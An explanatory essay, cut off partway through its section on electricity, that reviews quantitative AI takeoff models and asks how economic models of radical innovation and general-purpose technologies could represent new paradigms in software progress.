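# Economic growth models of radical innovation and how they could represent new paradigms in AI takeoff models

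## What takeoff models calculate and what a new paradigm would change

AI takeoff is a period in which AI systems do much of the research that improves AI, so their capabilities may grow much faster than before. A takeoff model is a quantitative model of how fast those capabilities would grow. The idea of takeoff goes back at least to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than any person at intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, and would set off an "intelligence explosion". *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill) uses that term for a rapid increase in capabilities caused by AI systems designing better AI systems. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reserves it for the stricter case in which capabilities reach infinity in finite time.

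Takeoff modellers mostly borrow their equations from growth economics, which explains rising productivity by research. The same field has several models of radical innovation, in which progress comes in leaps, as when a technology such as electricity changes many industries at once or a new kind of product displaces an old one. Takeoff modellers have made little use of these. They usually represent all software progress by one smoothly growing number, which covers both small adjustments to training and inventions such as the transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models. Whether this simplification matters depends on that number's role in the equations.

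### Software efficiency and effective compute

Developers can improve an AI system with more computing power or better software. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) count basically everything apart from the hardware as software, from the general principle of deep learning (train many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data) to efficiency tweaks, prompting techniques and the programs that let a model use a web browser.

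Software efficiency, S, is how much capability this software gets from a given amount of computing power. Cunningham and colleagues measure it by how much computing power training needs to reach a fixed level of capability. If a new method reaches last year's level with a third of the computing power, S has tripled. When the fixed level is the accuracy with which OpenAI's GPT-2 predicted text, S rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. Some other estimates they collect are higher, at threefold a year for pretraining (the stage in which a model learns from a large body of text) and, in one case, tenfold a year for all of a developer's software.

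Effective compute is physical computing power multiplied by S, so a laboratory that doubles S on the same chips gains as much effective compute as one that doubles its chips and keeps the same software. With training compute growing four- to fivefold a year and S growing threefold, effective compute grows twelve- to fifteenfold. Eth and Davidson extend this accounting to advances that make models more capable as well as cheaper to run. They count such an advance as a doubling of software if it raises AI's cognitive output as much as a doubling of efficiency would. Under this treatment, the continuous multiplier, a new paradigm is equivalent to a thousand small tweaks that together multiply S by the same factor.

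### How research turns into software progress

The usual equation for the growth of S descends from Jones (1995), in *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth*. Earlier models had a "scale effect": a larger research workforce raised the growth rate itself, so that hiring more researchers meant permanently faster growth. The economist Charles Jones argued that the record of the industrialised economies contradicts this, and changed the model to fit. In his idea production function, the flow of new ideas depends on research effort and on the ideas people already have:

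dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is the stock of ideas, L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant for how productive each of them is. The exponent λ, usually between 0 and 1, stands for duplicated effort. Two teams working at the same time will sometimes make the same discovery or get in each other's way, and at λ = 0.5 a doubling of staff raises the output of ideas by only 41 percent. The exponent β, which is greater than zero, stands for ideas getting harder to find. Its effect is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which gives the growth rate:

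(dA/dt)/A = δ L^λ A^(−β)

With a fixed number of researchers, growth slows as A rises. It stays constant only if L^λ rises in step with A^β, which requires

growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of L

Economists call this theory semi-endogenous. Research inside the model produces growth, but the long-run growth rate depends on how fast the number of researchers grows, which in Jones's version depends on population growth.

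Estimates of β differ widely between fields. Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, puts it at about 3 for the US economy, taking λ as 1, and at about 0.2 for Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Even for chips, the research effort needed for each doubling rose 18-fold from the early 1970s to the end of the period studied, while density kept growing at about 35 percent a year.

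For software, the ratio λ/β is the returns to software research, r. It is the number of times S doubles when cumulative research input doubles. (If research input grows at a steady rate, its running total grows at the same rate, so the ratio of growth rates equals the ratio of doublings.) With λ = 1, Jones's figures correspond to an r of about one third for the US economy and about 5 for chips. Cunningham and colleagues put r very roughly at 1 for AI software, because they take both efficiency and research effort to be tripling each year. The behaviour of a takeoff model changes at r = 1, so this estimate is too rough to show which behaviour to expect.

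### Closing the loop

A company adds human researchers by hiring. Once AI systems do the research, the size of the workforce depends on S itself, because twice the software efficiency lets the same chips do twice the research labour. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, writes this as L = CA, where C is the computing power devoted to AI research. With S in place of A, and C held constant, the Jones equation becomes

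dS/dt = δ (CS)^λ S^(1−β) = δ C^λ S^(1+λ−β)

and the growth rate of S is proportional to S^(λ−β). Each doubling of S multiplies the contribution of research labour by 2^λ and the difficulty of further progress by 2^β. If λ is larger than β, so that r is above 1, growth speeds up with every doubling. If r is below 1 it slows down, and at exactly 1 it is exponential. (Ord uses the letter r for the whole exponent 1+λ−β. That quantity also crosses 1 when λ equals β, but is otherwise a different number.)

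Eth and Davidson illustrate this with a toy example. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency, so after two months the same hardware runs two AI researchers. If the next doubling needs six papers and the one after it eighteen, two researchers take three months over the six papers, four researchers take four and a half months over the eighteen, and progress fizzles out. If the next doubling needs only three papers, it takes a month and a half, later doublings come faster still, and mathematically, infinitely many doublings fit into the first eight months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress speeds up if the number of papers per doubling grows by less than a factor of two each time and slows down if it grows by more. The two examples correspond to r of about 0.63 and 1.7, respectively.

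### A baseline example

The same reasoning gives a numerical baseline for comparing models. Suppose that AI has just taken over AI research, that computing power is fixed, and that the first doubling of S takes one month. Since each doubling changes the growth rate by a factor of 2^(λ−β), each one takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. Substituting β = λ/r, and writing p for λ, turns this into

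2^(p(1/r − 1))

Eth and Davidson also picked the one-month start for illustration, and p = 0.5 is illustrative too. Twelve doublings multiply S by 4,096.

| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Twelfth doubling | All twelve doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.16 | 5.1 months | 31 months |
| 1 | 1 | 1 month | 12 months |
| 1.2 | 0.94 | 16 days | 8.9 months |
| 2 | 0.84 | 4.5 days | 5.5 months |

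The paths separate slowly. After three doublings, the r = 2 case is only about a month ahead of the r = 0.7 case, so someone watching from inside would have trouble telling an acceleration from a slowdown. The timing also depends on p. Eth and Davidson leave duplicated effort out of their illustrations, which amounts to setting p = 1. The twelve doublings then take 99 months at r = 0.7 and 3.4 months at r = 2. A lower p brings every case closer to the twelve months that the doublings take at r = 1.

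Taken literally, the formula also implies infinitely many doublings within 6.3 months at r = 2. Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes this will happen, and argues that it should not because each round of improvement (designing a system, training it and putting it to work on the next one) takes time, which Ord calls the generation time. However large the gain per round, capability cannot reach infinity by a fixed date unless the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough. Rewriting the program around a model can take seconds, but improving pretraining takes months and developing a new chip-making technology takes decades. A doubling time of 4.5 days is already much shorter than a round of pretraining improvement. The baseline is therefore useful for comparing models over a finite range of S, and is least reliable where growth is fastest.

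### What a paradigm is

In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), the philosopher and historian of science Thomas Kuhn used "paradigm" for the shared achievements and methods within which scientists do their ordinary puzzle-solving, until enough problems build up that a different framework replaces them. In 1982, the economist Giovanni Dosi applied the idea to technology. He described a technological paradigm as a common pattern for solving a selected set of technical problems, within which engineers make steady progress while mostly ignoring the alternatives.

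Deep learning is a paradigm in this sense, and the transformer is one on a smaller scale. Refining a paradigm is incremental innovation, while opening a new one is radical innovation. Whether an advance counts as radical depends on one's perspective. The transformer was radical for people who built translation systems on older network designs, but it left the general method of deep learning intact.

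### Four places where a paradigm can enter

A new paradigm could change the level of S, the returns r, the ceiling, or the relation between effective compute and capabilities. These changes would have different consequences, but the continuous multiplier represents them all as growth in S.

The simplest change is a jump in the level of S. An architecture that needs one eighth of the computing power gives three doublings at once. In the closed-loop equation, S sets the size of the AI workforce and also tracks how many of the easy improvements are gone. Raising S eightfold therefore supplies more researchers but makes their work harder, as if they had already found all the improvements along the way. At r = 0.7 and p = 0.5, the added difficulty outweighs the effect of the larger workforce, and growth after the jump runs at 64 percent of its earlier rate. But a new approach may come with its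 own supply of easy improvements. If difficulty stays where it was, growth after the same jump runs 2.8 times as fast as before.

A new paradigm could instead change r without immediately changing S. Its problems might divide more easily among many AI researchers working at once, which would raise λ, or progress might use up the remaining ideas more slowly, which would lower β. If r rose from 0.7 to 1.2, progress would look almost the same at first but would then speed up instead of slowing down. Historical estimates of r average over whatever happened in the years they cover. An estimate from data that span the arrival of the transformer in 2017 already includes one shift, so a modeller who adds further shifts risks counting the same progress twice.

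Diminishing returns of the Jones kind slow progress without ever stopping it, which Ord regards as a by-product of the power-law form. To add a ceiling, a modeller can multiply the right-hand side by (1 − S/S_max), which is close to 1 while S is small and equals 0 when S reaches S_max. Ord lists several kinds of ceiling, from the limits of intelligence itself to the limits of the available training data. One of them belongs to the algorithmic paradigm, because even the best possible neural network may fall far short of what another approach could do with the same computing power. A new paradigm would then raise S_max, and the benefit would depend almost entirely on how close S was to the old ceiling when the paradigm arrived. A ceiling ten times higher speeds up growth by less than 1 percent if S is at 1 percent of the old ceiling, but about ninefold if S is at 90 percent.

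The relation between effective compute and capabilities is the hardest of the four to model. Modellers commonly assume that capability depends only on the product of S and computing power. Cunningham and colleagues use this assumption to calibrate their model, measuring capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They find that the score rises by about 6.5 points for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of training compute, or roughly 4.5 points per doubling. A new paradigm could increase the gain per doubling or raise the score at every level of compute.

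The simple product may also be wrong. Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme alternative in which capability equals min(S, T) × T, where T is training compute. If T is 100, raising S from 10 to 100 multiplies capability by ten, but raising S further adds nothing until T grows. They were responding to evidence from Hans Gundlach and colleagues that algorithmic gains have been larger for large training runs than for small ones. If capability works this way, a much better paradigm might add nothing without more chips, which matters a good deal for a theory of takeoff on fixed hardware.

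Ord raises a different kind of difficulty. Much recent progress relies on training models with rewards that a computer can check, and a system built on current methods might still do badly on tasks with no clean check, even with unlimited effective compute. If a new approach learned such tasks well, its efficiency relative to the old approach would have no finite value, because no amount of computing power would let the old approach match it. Eth and Davidson's convention avoids this problem by valuing software by its contribution to AI research, but it leaves out any ability that AI research does not use.

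### Questions for each economic model

Economic models of radical innovation differ in which of these changes they allow. They also contain assumptions that have no counterpart in the Jones equation. Building one of these models into a takeoff model requires answering six questions.

1. What triggers the shift? It might come at random, or when the old approach runs short of improvements, or when somebody combines existing ideas in a new way.
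2. How large is it? Every shift could be one step of fixed size, or most could be small and a few enormous.
3. What changes afterwards: the level of S, the returns, the ceiling, or what effective compute can achieve?
4. Is there an initial cost? Researchers may have to rebuild their tools and retrain their models before the new approach beats the old one, so that progress dips before it rises.
5. Does more research bring the shift sooner?
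6. What data could fit the model?

Whether research effort makes new paradigms arrive sooner matters far more in a takeoff than in ordinary times. By the end of the baseline's twelve doublings, research labour has grown 4,096-fold and its contribution to progress, at p = 0.5, has grown 64-fold. If new paradigms arrived once every ten years before the takeoff and their frequency rises in proportion to that contribution, they would by then be arriving about every two months. If their timing doesn't depend on research effort, for instance because each one requires slow experiments or a new generation of chips, a nine-month takeoff would probably end before the next one arrived.

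The main weakness of all these models is their data. Modellers fit r to yearly growth in efficiency and research effort, and a yearly average looks much the same whether the gain came from many small steps or one large one. AI has also had only a few advances that most researchers would call new paradigms, so estimates of how often they occur and how large they are rest on those few cases or on analogies with older technologies.

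## Current takeoff models and their smooth progress

Since 2023, takeoff modellers have extended the closed-loop equation to include limits on experiments, a ceiling on software, separate skills for coding and judgement, and training runs that take time. They have mostly left new paradigms out of the equations, discussing them instead in lists of limitations and in their own commentary.

### Scaling the current paradigm

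Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, published an early formal takeoff model in 2023, Tom Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about takeoff speeds*. AI Futures (2025), the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, describes the model as starting from an estimate, based on the human brain, of the effective compute needed to train artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost everything. Davidson divides research on AI software and hardware into many tasks and estimates the gap in effective compute between AI that can do 20 percent of them and AI that can do them all. As effective compute grows across that gap, AI takes over more tasks and research input rises. A Jones-type equation converts the extra input into a higher S, and S multiplied by training compute gives the new level of effective compute.

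In this framework, all progress is growth in effective compute, and AGI requires some amount of it. Someone who thinks that current methods lack an essential ingredient can only raise the amount required. The forecast date then depends on how fast effective compute grows, regardless of whether anybody finds the ingredient. Effective compute has grown faster than Davidson expected. His original settings gave AGI in 2040, and AI Futures reports that newer data on compute and algorithms bring the median forward to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

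### How much progress fits into a year

Davidson did not claim that the 2023 model handles the period after full automation well. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, simulate that period directly. They start when AI can replace every researcher at a company with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, and they hold computing power fixed from then on. Their equations are

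dS/dt = a R^λ S^(1−β)

R = (bL)^α (cC)^(1−α)

L = dS

Here L is AI research labour, C is the computing power for experiments, and a, b, c and d are constants. The new element is R, which combines labour with experiments. Doubling labour doesn't double the computing power for experiments, so it multiplies R by only 2^α, or 1.41 at their median α of 0.5. Combining the three equations gives the same rule for doubling times as the baseline, 2^(p(1/r − 1)), with p = λα and r = λα/β. In this form, a given percentage increase in labour always raises R by the same percentage, however scarce experiments become. A modeller who expects experiments to become a hard limit would choose a different form.

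| Parameter | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to software research, r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the ceiling, in orders of magnitude | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Returns to parallel labour, p | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The initial speed-up is how many times faster software improves on the day full automation arrives. Surveys of researchers suggested values between 10 and 28, and the equations suggested 15. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median of 8 because weaker AI systems would already have made some of the easy gains.

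Their estimate of r = 1.2 shows how a model can include a new paradigm within a single parameter. They start from 1.4, an estimate by the research group Epoch AI for computer-vision training. They double it because more efficient training also produces more capable models, then multiply by about 1.45 for improvements made after pretraining, to reach about 4. Those improvements include the techniques behind o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. Reasoning models are a plausible example of a new paradigm, and in this calculation they account for part of the factor of 1.45. They then lower the estimate to 3 because experimental computing power stops growing, to 1.7 because researchers no longer get to pick the easy improvements at each new scale of hardware, and to 1.2 because returns probably worsen as software advances.

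The ceiling is the limit for software under any paradigm. Davidson and Houlden guess that the first fully automated researchers would need 2 to 6 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) more computing power to train than a person uses in a lifetime of learning. They put human learning another 4 to 10 orders of magnitude below the limit, partly because the brain sees little data for its size and can adjust its connections using only local information. They admit that gains this large would far exceed anything on record. The largest they cite is a hundredfold gain over three years in the efficiency of reaching GPT-2's performance. Refinements of the transformer alone seem unlikely to cover 11 orders of magnitude, so the model probably already includes several new paradigms, spread evenly along the path to the ceiling.

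The model subtracts a constant from r at every doubling of S, so that r reaches zero at the ceiling. Unlike the factor (1 − S/S_max), this makes the ceiling matter from the first doubling. In the median case, when S has covered half the distance to the ceiling (in doublings), r has fallen to 0.6 and each doubling takes 15 percent longer than the last. If a new paradigm then doubled the total distance, and r stayed proportional to the share of the distance remaining, r would rise to 0.9 and each doubling would take only 2 percent longer than the last. According to the paper, its assumption about r could be badly wrong in either direction. Returns might collapse far from the ceiling because further gains need huge experiments, or they might hold up until S is within a factor of ten of the ceiling.

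Davidson and Houlden ran the simulation many times with random draws from the four ranges. In 57 percent of runs, at least three years of AI progress happened within one year, and in 18 percent at least ten years did. Within four months, the figures were 41 and 12 percent. They advise readers to trust one significant figure at most. A year of progress here means a year at the recent pace, with more computing power and better software each contributing half. If only software improves, three years of progress therefore requires six years' worth of software gains, or 24 doublings at the recent rate of one every three months.

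At the model's median values, the first doubling takes 11 days, the ninth is the quickest at about ten days, and the twenty-fourth takes more than three weeks. All 24 together take about ten months, compared with nine if every doubling had taken 11 days, with no feedback. The speed of the median result therefore comes almost entirely from the eightfold jump at the start, which is an assumed input, rather than from acceleration.

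They also acknowledge two possibilities that smooth trends leave out. Superhuman AI might find qualitatively new kinds of progress, amounting to a radical paradigm shift, or the current paradigm might stop yielding progress soon after automation. They conclude that their distribution gives too little probability to both extremes. They say thirty years of progress in one year would take either 30 orders of magnitude of efficiency gains or a major paradigm shift. They think the shift is more likely and describe it as bringing massive progress without much more effective compute. Because they measure progress in effective compute, their model would not register such a shift.

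### Research taste

Davidson and Houlden convert every improvement in AI into an equivalent number of extra parallel workers. AI Futures considers this an unnatural unit and built its December 2025 model around research taste instead, meaning skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. Once AI has automated coding, the scarce resource is computing power for experiments, so more coding labour helps less and less, while better taste gets more out of each experiment.

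Suppose that taste doubles m times for each doubling of effective compute, and that, as before, β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With computing power fixed and only taste improving, the growth rate of S is proportional to S^(m−β). Growth accelerates if m is larger than β, which AI Futures calls a taste-only singularity. In the median case m is 0.248 and β is 0.315, equivalent to an r of 0.79, so taste alone is not enough. Each doubling of AI's contribution to research speed takes about 20 percent longer than the one before. (Such a doubling needs about four doublings of S, each of which takes about 5 percent longer than the last.)

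The uncertainty around this median is wide. Successive doublings got faster in 38 percent of simulations, and in 17 percent they sped up at least as sharply as in the group's earlier *AI 2027* model. Separately, AI Futures gives a 38 percent probability that takeoff is as fast as that earlier model's median. Takeoff can be quick even without a taste-only singularity, because AI Futures lets computing power keep growing. With modeller Eli Lifland's parameters, the chance that superintelligence follows the automation of coding is 26 percent within one year and 43 percent within three.

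Lifland uses his own judgement to raise these figures to 30 and 60 percent, partly because a company with vast amounts of AI labour could move to research that needs fewer experiments. That would change the relation between labour and progress, much as a new paradigm might, and the model cannot represent such a change.

Paradigm shifts appear only in the commentary of Lifland's co-author Daniel Kokotajlo. He is skeptical of most claims about what deep learning can't do, since the past decade overturned so many of them, but he finds two limitations plausible: models don't keep learning after deployment, and they need far more data than people do. He doubts that AI must overcome either limitation before it can automate most AI research, and he expects paradigm shifts of this sort soon after automation speeds up research. If he is right, new paradigms would be most frequent during takeoff, the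 period that the smooth equations are meant to describe. He also wonders in passing whether to model new paradigms as a yearly chance that the trend's slope changes.

### Feedback loops and growth spurts

Cunningham and colleagues put less weight on the exact form of the research equation and more on quantities that a company could measure. They describe each link in the feedback loop by an elasticity, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1 percent. AI capabilities sustain their own acceleration if the elasticities around the loop multiply to more than 1:

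(return to research) × (response of research effort to capability) × (response of capability to S) > 1

With their values for the return to research (roughly 1) and the response of capability to S (6.5 points on the Epoch index), the loop is strong enough if one extra point raises research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15 percent. They estimate the actual figure from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold productivity gain from AI. They spread this gain over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025 when the evidence for any gain was inconclusive, and Claude Opus 4.8. The sixteenth root of 4 is 1.09, so each point adds 9 percent, which gives the loop about 60 percent of the strength it needs. They think the engineers probably overestimated their gain, but also that the response to each point has been rising.

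The threshold depends on the other two factors. If a new paradigm raised the return to research from 1 to 1.7, a response of 9 percent would be enough. A new paradigm could also raise the response of capability to S, or the response of research effort, for instance by giving AI better taste. Cunningham and colleagues treat the elasticities as values at one moment, which may change as AI advances, so a paradigm shift fits their framework as a change in one or more of them. They have no equation for when such a change would come.

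They do model one way for progress to come in bursts. AI will probably help with some parts of training a model much more than others, and this can produce a growth spurt that runs out. Suppose that training consists of two processes whose computing costs add up:

1/S = 1/S₁ + 1/S₂

If AI improves only the second process, that process soon accounts for hardly any of the cost, and further improvements to it barely reduce the total. If each process initially costs one unit and AI makes the second a thousand times cheaper, the total falls from 2 units to 1.001, so ten doublings in one component produce slightly less than one doubling overall. A low limit on how much one component can improve has a similar effect. If the low-level programs that run a model's calculations already use half of a chip's capacity, they can improve by a factor of two at most.

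Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking whether a change worked takes few resources, as with making a trained model cheaper to run, and less with designing new architectures. Extending their example shows why this matters for new paradigms. Suppose a new architecture reduces the first process from 1 unit to 0.125. Before the spurt, the total would fall from 2 units to 1.125, an improvement of about 1.8 times. After the spurt, it would fall from 1.001 to 0.126, an improvement of almost eight times. A discovery in the neglected component is therefore worth much more once AI has used up the gains in the other one, whereas under the continuous multiplier it would be worth the same at either time.

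AI systems' capabilities may be similarly unbalanced. Cunningham and colleagues separate the narrow capabilities that improve AI algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the wider economy. Only the narrow ones feed back into algorithmic progress, so algorithms could improve ever faster while most other abilities lag. AI research agents might be good at raising benchmark scores but poor at major breakthroughs, such as models that learn efficiently in unfamiliar environments. Cunningham and Manish Shetty's apple-picking model, in which agents soon exhaust the easy optimisations, also suggests this. But a narrow system might come across a major breakthrough while trying to raise a benchmark score.

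They also reply to the worry that better algorithms improve AI only when developers also have more computing power. Developers may have found algorithms suited to large training runs because they kept buying more chips and had little reason to look for anything else. With a fixed supply of chips, they might look for methods that make better use of small runs. Evidence from a period of rapid scaling would then be a poor guide to takeoff on fixed hardware.

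### How long each round takes

All these models allow growth to accelerate, and in the simple power-law version any acceleration leads to infinite capability by a fixed date. Ord shows that this is a peculiarity of the power law. If dS/dt = f(S), the time S takes to grow from S₀ to infinity is the integral of 1/f(S) from S₀ upwards. This time is finite if f(S) is S raised to any power above 1, but infinite if f(S) = S log S. In the S log S case, the growth rate is log S, so it keeps rising, and S grows as an exponential of an exponential but stays finite at every date. This could happen if S counted AI researchers and each one's productivity rose in proportion to the logarithm of their total number. Ord concedes that a small amount of duplicated effort, or ideas getting slightly harder to find, would prevent it.

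Growth of this kind becomes relevant when improvement comes in rounds, each lasting one generation time. Capability reaches infinity by a fixed date, a singularity, only if the total length of all the rounds is finite and the total gain is infinite. Rounds that halve in length each time meet both conditions, even if each adds only a fixed amount to capability. Rounds lasting 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a year, and so on, can't produce a singularity however much each one achieves, because their total length is infinite. Since real rounds probably have some minimum length, Ord expects accelerating growth without a singularity to be the normal case. Monthly growth of 10 percent, then 20, then 30, would be alarming, but wouldn't show that a singularity was coming.

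Ord thinks takeoff could plausibly begin with exponential growth at human speed and accelerate as AI shortened each round of improvement. Once rounds reached their minimum length, growth would settle into a much faster exponential and finally level off. A new paradigm might change this minimum length. Models that learned continuously while in use might not need a long retraining run for each improvement. A paradigm that required new chips would make the rounds longer.

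Models written in doubling times can't distinguish shorter rounds from larger gains per round. If a round takes three months and doubles S, then S grows 16-fold in a year. A new paradigm could raise this to 256-fold either by quadrupling S in each round or by halving the length of the rounds, and in both cases S would double every six weeks. But only further shortening of the rounds could in principle lead to a singularity.

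Other modellers have started to account for training time. In a variant of their simulation, Davidson and Houlden assume that the length of training runs must halve whenever the pace of software progress doubles, so developers have to use some of their software gains to shorten training. This hardly changes the results, but they set no minimum length for a training run. The AI Futures modellers now simulate the leading model's training run explicitly, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely, according to their *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026). Lifland also slightly raised the parameters for research taste, which has the opposite effect, after early results from a new evaluation suggested that research taste is improving faster.

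### What one number can absorb

A single scalar measure of progress can represent some kinds of paradigm shift well. A one-off gain in efficiency appears as a number of doublings, and a lasting change in the pace of progress appears as a new slope. If shifts are frequent enough to average out, a smooth trend may still approximate progress closely. Reasoning models are a recent test of this. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90 percent acceleration in its capabilities index to April 2024, at about the time that reasoning models appeared. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributes it to reasoning models.

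A forecaster can refit the slope after such a shift, but then has to decide which slope will last. In AI Futures' December 2025 post, Kokotajlo extrapolates the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take a person. With steady exponential growth, his settings put the automation of coding in 2034. With the faster doubling time seen since companies scaled up reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results), the date is 2030. He suspects the faster pace is temporary, because reinforcement learning can't keep increasing its share of training compute indefinitely. The two forecasts differ by four years even though the shift has already happened and the scalar can represent it as a change of slope.

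The choice of scalar can also hide a shift. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that AI companies compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. In reply, Kaplan (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this score, taken after pretraining, doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same pretraining loss (the logarithm of perplexity), at about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index, according to figures from Kaplan reported in The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Perplexity alone would have shown no progress between the two models.

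A broader index avoids this mistake, but a model that uses one still has to relate capability to effective compute. The AI Futures modellers assume that each tenfold increase in effective compute adds a constant number of points to the Epoch index. Their *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* nevertheless calls the idea that one number for training compute determines capability "increasingly fraught".

If S is a model's only variable, growth with a given amount of computing power depends only on the current value of S. Two developers with equal S and equal computing power must then progress equally fast, even if one has nearly exhausted its approach and the other has just started a new one. In the power-law version, growth always speeds up or always slows down, except in the borderline case where it is constant. Davidson and Houlden's declining r allows one acceleration followed by one slowdown. Progress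 can stop and restart only if the equations include a second variable, such as how many improvements a paradigm has left, or some outside event. A temporary setback while researchers rebuild their tools has the same requirement, since, as Ord notes, capability can't dip and then recover if its rate of change depends on capability alone. Cunningham and colleagues' pair of components supplies a second variable, but they use it to explain how a spurt ends, without saying what would start the next one.

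## General-purpose technologies and the delay before they pay

The missing second variable may be the number of supporting inventions a new technology has. Steam engines, electricity and computers are what economists call general-purpose technologies. They did little for productivity until people had developed the machines, methods and skills that made them useful. Some economic models of such technologies track both how good a technology is and how many supporting inventions it has.

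### Three properties and a two-way incentive

Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg's *General Purpose Technologies: "Engines of Growth"?*, circulated in 1992 and published in 1995, describes a general-purpose technology as one that many sectors use, that keeps improving, and that makes innovation in those sectors more productive. Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey, in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, add that it has no close substitutes, which rules out the felt-tip pen despite its many uses. They also note that such technologies start out crude. The electronic computer clearly became a general-purpose technology between 1950 and 1990, but nobody can name the exact year.

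Because of the third property, improvements in the technology and in its applications make each other more profitable. Faster chips made it worthwhile to write spreadsheet programs, and demand for spreadsheets made it worthwhile to design faster chips. But neither chipmakers nor software companies collect the full benefit of their own work. Suppose a chipmaker could make an improvement for $10 million that would bring it $6 million in extra profit and bring three software companies $3 million each. The improvement is worth $15 million in total, but the chipmaker won't make it because it would lose $4 million. The software companies then drop some projects that needed the better chip, which makes the next improvement worth less to the chipmaker.

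Bresnahan and Trajtenberg concluded that if the two sides deal with each other only through ordinary market transactions, innovation on both sides is "too little, too late". It comes late because each side has to guess what the other will do. A software company that needs two years to write a program should start two years before the chip goes on sale, but it can't unless it knows what the chip will be like.

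This problem is milder within a single AI company, which employs both the people who design a new kind of network and the people who write the programs to run it. It is more serious between companies. A chip designer has little reason to build hardware for an approach that nobody uses at scale, and a laboratory has little reason to scale up an approach that runs badly on available chips.

### Sowing and reaping

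Helpman and Trajtenberg (1994), in *A Time to Sow and a Time to Reap*, turned the idea into a model of growth. A series of general-purpose technologies arrives, each more productive than the last, and each needs its own components. (A boiler is no help to a factory that runs on electricity.) A standard production function for output from one such technology is

Y = A (x₁^θ + x₂^θ + … + xₙ^θ)^(1/θ)

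Here A is the technology's basic productivity, n is the number of different components that people have developed for it, and x₁ to xₙ are the amounts of each. The exponent θ, between 0 and 1, measures how easily one component can stand in for another. If X workers make the components, one unit each, and divide themselves equally among the n kinds, this simplifies to

Y = A n^((1−θ)/θ) X

Output per worker therefore depends on both A and n. A brilliant new technology with very few components is worse than an old one with many. Producers switch when the new one gives at least as much output per worker, which requires

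n_new / n_old ≥ (A_old / A_new)^(θ/(1−θ))

If θ = 0.5, output per worker is A times n. Suppose the old technology has 100 components and the new one has an A four times as high, so the new one needs 25 components to match the old one's output per worker. Suppose also that 20 of the economy's 100 workers leave production to develop these components, and finish five a year.

| Time since arrival | Components for the new technology | Technology in use | Output (100 = before arrival) |
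|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 5 | Old | 80 |
| 5 years | 25 | Switch | 80 |
| 10 years | 50 | New | 160 |
| 20 years | 100 | New | 320 |

Output immediately falls by a fifth, because a fifth of the workers have moved to work that doesn't yet produce anything people can use. It stays there for five years and passes its old level only after six and a quarter years. Cumulative output since the new technology arrived catches up with what the old technology would have produced only at the end of year ten. Helpman and Trajtenberg found similar cycles in their model, with slow growth or decline in the sowing phase and rapid growth in the reaping phase, and simulated them over a wide range of parameters.

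Nobody earns anything from a new component during the sowing phase. Developers work on it because they expect to sell it after the switch, so the model assumes they recognise the technology's value early. It also takes the arrival of each new technology as given.

Both assumptions matter for takeoff, and a simpler version of the model shows why. Let each technology need only one component, which researchers find with a hazard rate a (the chance per year of finding it, given that they haven't yet). Once they have found it, the next technology arrives with hazard rate b. If each technology multiplies productivity by γ, then

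average growth rate = ln γ / (1/a + 1/b)

The denominator is the average length of a full cycle. Research raises a, but in this version nobody tries to find the next general-purpose technology, which arrives as a by-product of using the current one. With γ = 4 and average waits of 5 years for the component and 20 years for the next technology, growth averages 5.5 percent a year. If a rose 64-fold, as the contribution of research labour does in the baseline takeoff, the sowing phase would shrink from five years to about a month, but growth would rise only to 6.9 percent. More research by AI systems would then add almost no further growth, because the wait for the next technology would already take up nearly the whole cycle.

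### Electricity, computers and the productivity J-curve

The best-known case comes from the economic historian Paul David's 1990 account of how American factories adopted electricity. Early on, factory owners often installed one large electric motor to turn the central shaft that a steam engine had turned before, and changed nothing else. The larger gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor. Machines no longer had to line up with the shaft, so owners could rearrange the floor, or the whole building, around the flow of work. Thomas Edison had opened a power station in New York in 1882, but productivity growth in US manufacturing didn't rise sharply until after the First World War. It exceeded 5 percent a year between 1919 and 1929.

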